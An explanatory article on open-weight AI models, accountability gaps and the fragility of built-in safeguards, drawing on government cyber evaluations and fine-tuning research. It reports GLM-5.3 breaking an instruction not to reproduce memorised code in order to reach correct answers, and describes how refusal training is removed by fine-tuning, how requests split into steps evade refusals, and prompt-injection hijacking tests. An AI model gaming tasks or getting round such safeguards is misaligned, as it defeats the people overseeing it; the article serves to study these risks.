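# Open-weight AI models and the accountability gap: who can govern them after release, and who answers for harm

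## What is an accountability gap in open-weight AI?

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what comes out when a user types something in. The model's developer sets the weights by training the model on many examples. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. It is open-weight if the developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and change it. After publishing the weights, the developer can no longer control or see what users do with the model, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

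An open-weight release shares less than an open-source one. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so people who download such a model can alter it freely without knowing what went into it. Meta and Alibaba both publish models this way, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 for the first time since 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent tests.

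The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, such as text in a language the original handled badly. People also merge several models into one or compress a model to run on cheaper machines, and neither step needs new data. NTIA notes that all of this takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. The result is a derivative, which other people can modify in turn.

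Suppose a dental practice wants an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions after hours. A developer has published a general-purpose model. A volunteer fine-tunes it on medical conversations so that it answers health questions more readily, and uploads the new version to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A second volunteer compresses that version to fit on an office computer. A small software company builds the compressed version into a booking system, which it sells to the practice. One night a patient with an infected tooth asks the assistant about painkillers. The reply gives twice the safe dose, and the patient takes that amount and ends up in hospital.

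The two volunteers are modifiers, Hugging Face is the host, and the software company and the practice are both deployers, since each puts the model to use in a product or service. They and the patient are all downstream of the developer. Here the patient is both the end user and the person harmed, but these are often different people. Someone who loses savings to a fraudster's fake messages may never have used the model that wrote them. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal and favours open weights, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that this arrangement "unbundles" control. With a closed model, one company usually trains the model, runs it, sets the terms and ships the fixes.

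An accountability gap is a situation in which harm can occur and no party both has the means to prevent it and must answer for it. In this case, the volunteers may have no money and no known names. The developer has money and expert staff but never saw the version that did the damage. The practice is easy to find, but nobody who works there could test a language model. Plenty of harm involving open-weight models leaves no gap. If the software company had employed competent testers, skipped the tests to save a week and then had to defend that choice in court, it would be answering for the harm, even though the patient would still be in hospital.

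### Answering to whom?

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything they approve of, and Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation. They need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

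On this definition, openness alone is not accountability. A developer that publishes detailed test results informs the public, but this doesn't give any particular body the power to question the developer or act on its answers. Bovens treats transparency as something a forum needs to do its work. He was writing about European Union institutions, whose officials already answered to parliaments, courts and auditors. A volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model has no such standing forum, and the closest equivalent is the comment section under the upload, unless a court, a regulator or the host takes an interest.

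Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out three conditions that most philosophical accounts share: the person's action helped cause the outcome, the person could have considered the likely consequences, and the person was free to act otherwise. Liability is narrower than either, since it is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm.

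In the dental case, the three could easily fall on different people. The first volunteer may deserve a good deal of blame, yet no one may ever contact them. The software company may have to pay the patient even if it was not careless. A regulator may question the developer about its tests and reprimand it in public, while the developer may still owe the patient nothing. Societies sometimes separate these on purpose. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) observes that the party who has to answer may not have directly caused the harm, but may have the money to pay, a senior position or the ability to explain what happened.

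### The problem of many hands

The first of two older ideas behind the term comes from the study of government. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wanted to judge each person by what they caused, what they knew and what they could have chosen, rather than take the usual shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody.

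In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) later argued against the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". A modifier can offer this excuse for a reckless derivative, and a developer can offer it for a release when rival models are already online. Thompson answered that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone who could have taken that person's place, so nobody is responsible. He therefore adjusted the test of causation. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Under this test, the volunteer whose version the software company picked is still a cause of the harm, even if the company would otherwise have picked a near-identical version. That does not make the volunteer the main cause, or responsible for all of the harm.

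Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She listed it with three other barriers to accountability: programmers' habit of treating bugs as inevitable, people's readiness to blame the computer, and the software industry's practice of claiming ownership while disclaiming liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, returned to these barriers a quarter of a century later. They found that ready-made models make the problem of many hands recursive, because a team that fine-tunes someone else's model builds on a component that many people made. They also thought the difficulty of tracing harm back through these layers was a technical problem that people could solve, so a chain of development that nobody has documented should be distinguished from one that nobody could document.

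A classic computing case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Investigators found it hard to blame a single person, but they could study a known machine, and one of its operators testified that she had grown used to ignoring its cryptic error messages. In the dental case, investigators might have only a username instead of a witness like her.

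The analogy with large organisations starts to fail here. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to cope with many hands: hold the organisation itself to account, start from the top of its hierarchy, pick any member to answer for all, or weigh each individual's contribution. The first three assume that everyone involved belongs to one organisation. A forum can treat the developer or the software company as a single actor, but the chain as a whole has no chief executive and no bank account, and the developer has no authority over the volunteers. Thompson's own remedy was to appoint independent, knowledgeable overseers to find and repair flaws in an organisation's structure before the next disaster, but somebody must have the power to appoint them. In a chain of strangers, only a government, or a host with respect to the copies it stores, comes close to having that power.

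### The responsibility gap

The second idea concerns machines that nobody fully controls. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from an ordinary rule. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator is responsible for what happens, and otherwise the maker is. The operating manual marks the boundary because the operator gains control of the device by knowing how it will behave. For example, someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is alone responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

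Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning while in use break this rule. One of his examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings after installation, and the operator did nothing wrong. Neither had enough control to be fairly blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

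Open-weight models fit this only in part. Downloaded weights stay the same until somebody changes them. In the dental example, the weights changed because a volunteer ran a training job, and a company then chose the resulting model for its product. People made decisions at every step, so the gap does not come from a machine beyond anyone's control.

Two parts of Matthias's argument still hold, though. A neural network doesn't store facts or rules in a form that a person can read, so people have to test it to learn how it will behave. His point about the manual also applies with some force, because a general-purpose model has no precise specification of everything it will do, and the developer's documentation describes the original model, not later versions derived from it. People downstream therefore gain control of the model without the description that, for Matthias, made it fair to transfer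 responsibility to them as well.

### Who holds control, knowledge and money

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) give the closest account of how accountability breaks down, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They apply Bovens's definition to AI products that several companies assemble together. Each company depends on what the others do, and typically none has overall control. Each can also see only its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, a limit they call the accountability horizon. Assessing a risk properly requires knowing how someone built the system and where someone else is using it, and often nobody knows both.

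They had in mind AI sold as a service, where the provider runs the model on its own servers and can change the terms or cut a customer off. A developer that releases open weights gives up that power. Some of it passes to deployers, and skilled ones benefit because they can examine and alter a model that a service customer could only send questions to. The developer also sees less of how the model is used. A service provider at least has a customer account and a bill for usage, while a developer that publishes weights may have little more than a download count.

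| Actor | What it controls | What it usually knows | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, tests before release, the decision to publish | How it made the model and what its tests found | Any view of later versions and their uses |
| Modifier | The weights of its own version | What it changed | The original training data; money for tests or compensation |
| Host | Which copies stay on its platform | Which account uploaded each file | Any view of what people do after download |
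| Deployer | The data and tools the model can reach, human approval, logs | The setting and the people in it | Facts about the model's origins; people who can test it |
| End user | What to ask, and whether to act on the answer | Their own purpose | A way to check the answer |
| Person harmed | Usually nothing | The injury | Sometimes even the knowledge that a model played a part |

In practice, the roles in the table can overlap. One large company may modify, host and deploy a model, and in that case much of the problem disappears.

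Harm can also arise from interactions between the rows. Perhaps the first volunteer's fine-tuning made the dental model more likely to name a dose, the second volunteer's compression made it slightly worse with numbers, and neither change alone would have hurt anyone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "accountability fragmentation" for the result of such interactions and of risk knowledge that stays inside separate firms. Outsiders also lack a clear picture of who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds the documentation of these relationships relatively underdeveloped.

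Cobbe and colleagues warn that holding the wrong actor to account defeats the purpose, because the party that could have done better carries on as before. Holding the dental practice accountable for training data it never saw would be such a mistake. People disagree about whether it would also be a mistake to hold the developer accountable for a stranger's retraining of the model.

### What it takes to govern a model

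Having control of a model does not guarantee the ability to exercise it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about use, noting that people need computing power and technical skill to do anything with released weights. Governing a model also takes resources, and people who download the weights do not get the developer's resources with them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that modifiers, hosts and deployers each need governance arrangements suited to their role. Governance capacity is the staff, skills, money, information and authority needed to govern a model. This work has five parts.

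Testing comes first and includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail so that they find its faults before the public does. Someone at the software company would have had to ask the assistant a few hundred questions about doses, check the replies against a pharmacist's reference, and repeat the test after switching to the compressed version. Monitoring continues the checking after launch by keeping records of the model's outputs and having a person review them.

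Correction means repairing the model or replacing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the provider of a closed model can roll out a fix to every customer at once, whereas developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Somebody at the practice has to learn that a better version exists and install it. Incident response covers the hours and weeks after something goes wrong, when someone has to take the complaint, keep the evidence and warn others who run the same version. Accountability depends on incident response because a forum can judge little if the logs are gone by the time it examines the case.

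The last part is a person who has the authority to switch the system off and will do so even when it costs money. Thompson noticed a related tension in oversight. The people who know a system best have usually learned it from the inside, which tends to make them less independent. The dental practice has a simpler problem, which is that nobody there would know when to switch the system off, even though the receptionist can unplug the computer at any time.

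Capacity and accountability also affect each other. Bovens observes that people who expect a forum to judge them tend to adjust their conduct in advance. A deployer who expects no such judgment has less reason to pay for testers. Open-weight models therefore raise two questions that are hard to separate. The first is whether the people who receive a model have the capacity to govern what it can do. The second is who must answer for any harm that results if they don't.

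## What does a release hand over, and what stays with the developer?

A closed chatbot is more than a model. Programs on the developer's servers typically check each question before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user. The servers also keep records, which staff can use to close an account or change the service. An open-weight release hands over only the model, including any behaviour the developer trained into it, while the programs, records and staff stay with the developer.

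In August 2026 Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, said it had built systems to screen risky requests to its new GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai can only screen and monitor requests that pass through servers it runs, so somebody who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the protection that comes from training.

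| Safety function | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer records requests and looks for misuse | Lost to the developer; whoever runs a copy can keep logs or not bother |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and replies | Lost, unless whoever runs the copy installs filters |
| Account checks and bans | The developer decides who gets in and can shut people out | Lost; a host can ban an account, but files already downloaded keep working |
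| Patches | One change reaches every user at once | Weakened; the developer can publish a better version, but each user decides whether to switch |
| Withdrawal | The developer turns the model off | Lost, except on the developer's own servers |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Kept in the file but weakened, because users can retrain the model |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same distinction. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access, so a developer can't apply them to every copy of a public model. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily. Whether developers can make it last longer is a separate research question.

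Many developers that publish weights also sell access to the same model on their own servers, where they keep every function in the table, including those described as lost. Z.ai does this, and KrASIA reported that it at first limited the most sensitive security features of GLM-5.3 to selected partners and verified users. Other companies that run open-weight models for customers can also add filters. But after a release, a user who runs into any of these controls can run a copy without them.

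Besides refusal, developers train other safety behaviours into weights, such as resistance to hijacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested whether outsiders could hijack Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was handling. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI developed specially, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. That protection is useful to a company like the dental practice's software supplier, whose assistant reads messages from strangers. However, CAISI tested the original model, and someone who modifies it may change this behaviour unintentionally.

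Developers of closed models use their control after launch. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using its Claude models for work on breaking encryption. In June the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports both decisions. A foreign security firm that had built its work around Mythos would have lost access through no fault of its own.

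Many users want the weights because the developer can't interfere with how they use the model. The benefits AISI lists include that the provider cannot change or retire an open-weight model, and that users can run it privately without sending data to anyone. A clinic, for example, could keep patients' messages in its own building. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research, which requires looking inside a model. But the developer is equally unable to interfere when someone uses the model for fraud.

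### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can delete the weights from its own page, and a host can remove the copies it stores. Neither can delete copies that other people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can upload it again elsewhere. AISI therefore describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible".

Copies of released weights spread quickly. Z.ai put the GLM-5.3 weights on Hugging Face on 28 August 2026. By early September, the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. Probably far fewer people downloaded it, since one company can download a model many times. But recalling the model would require finding every copy, including those passed on privately, and no list of owners exists.

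The size of the file deters some people. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calculates that running the model takes at least 217 GB and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. An ordinary office computer falls far short of that, but a rented server can meet it, so the hurdle keeps out casual users more than it does a business or a criminal group with some money.

People can also get more out of a published model later than anyone could on the day of its release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks, using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Z.ai reports that the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 weights had been public since June, so anyone with enough skill and computing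 power could have tried the same thing, though few people have enough of either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the training needed more practice environments than Z.ai's developers could build by hand, so the company had AI agents build some of them. Still, a test on release day can't show the most a model will eventually do, and the developer can't take the model back if someone later makes it more capable.

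### How capable are the models?

This matters largely because open-weight models can be powerful. In its July 2026 study, AISI measured how well two of the strongest, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro (from the Chinese developer DeepSeek), could hack.

One part of the study had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen could be done by someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but little about security, and eight would normally require a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other part used simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Providers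 charge by the token.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

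The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI worked out these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length run on the simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| Task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

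The $1.19 run is worse value than it looks, because V4-Pro got less far into the network than the Opus models did. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed. The task comparisons are fairer because both models in each pair did the same work.

AISI trusted the network results less than the narrow-task results. It had fewer networks to test on, and a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at sticking to a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier targets than a well-run company's network. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the lag might not stay the same, because two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's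 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

The next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, seemed to confirm that warning. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it in July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessed it jointly. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two best closed models finished six and seven times. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The agencies called these results preliminary because they could run only a few tests. Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed reported. The DeepLearning.AI article took Kimi K3's failures as a sign that "the alarm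 may exceed the threat".

That argument was weaker by December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model, whose weights were released in November, with a closed Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5, and that each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, and, as in the earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held while the available capability had risen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match December's best closed models during 2027.

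Governments have measured hacking more carefully than any other field, and AISI cautions against assuming that its results apply elsewhere. In CAISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model six months older overall, compared with a four-month lag in hacking. The gap varied widely by subject. In competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 was within a few points of the closed models. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42%, while Mythos Preview scored 80%. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's Opus models for coding, but on that private test it scored well below an Opus model older than both. Training on similar questions can inflate a model's scores on public tests, so the private result probably deserves more weight.

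General-purpose rankings show a similar pattern. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on an index of nine tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, and the leading closed model scored 63. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, and the leader cost $2.34. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro had needed only 93 days to reach the level of a closed US model on another index. It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

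For an ordinary user, even these comparisons overstate the advantage of closed models in hacking. CAISI tested the closed models with their filters off to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with the filters on. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer, Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate. US models declined because of their guardrails, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A weaker model that would do the work was more useful to the investigators than a stronger one that refused, and the same is presumably true for attackers.

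### Z.ai's two releases

Z.ai published the GLM-5.2 weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and found its safeguards mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but far more often than US ones. CAISI scored those answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much they would help anyone. CAISI added that users who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these perform in tests. Z.ai had published its own coding results, but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

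The company was more cautious with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to their knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

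Z.ai released the model mostly to help defenders. Software companies and volunteers who maintain free programs can use a cheap, capable model to find flaws in their own code before criminals do. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Its partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that their trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

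CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, an analysis from Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In April, Anthropic had considered that ability dangerous enough to give Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

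Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave a similar warning in August, has the same interest. Some supporters of open models also have a financial interest. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's position with that of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more open US models. The article also quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who sees preventing a concentration of power as the clearest argument for openness.

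Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its claims against other sources, and its claims about capability hold up well. Z.ai's own figures also support them. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute measured more than twice the attack-writing ability of GLM-5.2. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the testing firm Irregular put the published version of GLM-5.3 through 13 realistic attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It failed the other ten every time, so it is far from reliable. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but that comparison is harder to accept on Anthropic's word because the company was testing its own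 product against a rival's.

### A developer can lack safety capacity too

People downstream may assume that a famous developer did the safety work before publishing a model, as the software company in the dental example might reasonably have done. Z.ai's record gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The model card for GLM-5.3, the page that introduces the model to people who download it, has long notes on how Z.ai ran its capability tests. In it, Z.ai acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but the card contains nothing about safeguards. The widely reported results of the partner trials were counts of flaws in other people's software, which are evidence of how well the model attacks but not of how often it would refuse a criminal.

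GLM-5.3's hacking ability was only partly a surprise. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but according to the DeepLearning.AI article, the company had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them. A developer that learns what its model can do near the end of training has little time left to design protections, and two weeks is a short time to make up for that.

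The weak safeguards have several possible explanations. Z.ai may have lacked people with the right skills. It may have put most of its effort into screening and monitoring on its own servers, which don't protect downloaded copies. Or it may have decided that a model that refuses security work would be useless to the defenders it wanted to help, since a request to find a flaw often looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Lack of money is a less convincing explanation because, although Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, CAISI notes that investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026.

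The reason makes little practical difference to people downstream. Irregular also told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. The firm had seen closed models rely on memorised code too. It advised organisations to test how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access or more freedom to act. Anyone who adopts GLM-5.3 and follows that advice has to do the testing or pay someone else to do it.

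## Do built-in safeguards survive when users can change the model?

The main protection that comes with a model's weights is refusal training, which usually follows the initial training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing such requests rather than answering them, until it declines them on its own.

The same numbers, called weights, that make a model refuse to help with a poisoning also help it write emails, and fine-tuning changes them. Training a model to write better recipes, for example, does nothing to preserve its refusals, because the recipes contain no requests that it should refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for how easily refusals fade, including that safety training may change only a small share of the weights and that models tend to revert towards behaviour from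 their original training, which used far more data.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a job better, but they can make it dangerous without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two models of the time, Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. The researchers trained both on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after the training. The share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so carelessness doesn't explain its result.

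Qi and colleagues gave the example of someone who turns a safe model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and never checks whether it survived. They also mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, which brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to about 20%, still far above where it had started.

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. They tested 357 models, including repeat runs and the originals, each on 440 harmful prompts in English and the same prompts in the language of its fine-tuning.

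The larger Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, hardly changed after training in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the original had. In English tests, however, the versions trained in other languages were mostly more cautious than the original. A clinic in Brazil that ran only an English safety test could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

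Some models refused more often after fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen model did so in eight of the nine languages, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so the training may simply have damaged it. General ability was a poor guide to safety, since a model's score on a knowledge test could hold steady while its compliance with harmful requests rose or fell sharply. All six models were small, and Hawkins and colleagues used fairly forceful training settings, although gentler settings also changed the models' behaviour.

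Safeguards may be even more fragile in models that process speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks on such models from single digits to as much as 87%. The experimenters chose harmless data that resembled harmful data, so the effect is likely to be smaller for most users.

A developer's test results therefore apply only to the file that the developer tested. A deployer who runs that file unchanged can still get some use from them, but the software company in the dental example could not. The first volunteer had trained the model to answer health questions more readily, which may have made it less likely to send patients to a pharmacist. The second volunteer had compressed it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026)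 lists compression and merging among the changes that can impair a model's safety. The company needed to test the version it was about to sell, in the languages its customers' patients speak, and to test again after every change.

Even that would have covered only part of the problem, because the safety tests in these studies measure whether a model helps with requests it should refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. The patient asked an ordinary question and got an incorrect number in reply. A model that refused every request it should could still make that mistake.

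### Training a model to resist change

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental tampering, in which someone unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for a good purpose, from malicious tampering, in which someone weakens them on purpose. Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for both before release. The best-known method is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR's inventors first trained a model to produce nonsense about dangerous topics, then simulated attempts to retrain it and adjusted the weights to make the nonsense survive those attempts.

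Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, people have consistently undone standard safety training within dozens of steps. TAR's inventors originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and concluded that progress on the problem was tractable. By the time Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) presented the method at a conference, they had lowered the claim to hundreds of steps.

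Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined TAR and a similar method called RepNoise. They repeated the inventors' tests with the same models and software, running each test five times and varying only the randomness in training. The published results fell within the range they observed, but in some runs the safeguards failed almost completely. The original RepNoise tests allowed no random variation, so repeating them would have given the same reassuring result every time. An attacker can keep trying, so a safeguard that fails in one run out of five offers little protection.

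The way the testers asked questions mattered too. On a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, the first TAR model scored about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the format used for chats, and read the model's full answers, it scored above 45%. It still had knowledge that it had appeared to lose. TAR's inventors released a second version that didn't have this flaw, but it often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The second version also did worse on a range of ordinary tests:

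| Test | Original Llama-3 model | Same model with TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| Short programming tasks | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests of other kinds that the model answered | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The oddest result is in the last row. TAR was supposed to suppress knowledge about weapons, but after the training the model was more willing to help with other kinds of harm. Qi and colleagues suspect that the training overwrote some of the model's old refusals, much as harmless fine-tuning does.

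One paper compares a model's safeguards with a burglar-resistant safe. A common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what the rating covers. The paper argues that claims about models should be equally specific. A safeguard that survives fine-tuning by honest users, but not a determined attacker, would still be worth having if its makers stated that limit.

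Later tests have found safeguards no more durable. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. For each kind, they searched for the settings that did the most damage to safety while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. A grading program rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under the worst tampering. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, though the effect would probably be smaller for an honest user who isn't looking for the most damaging settings.

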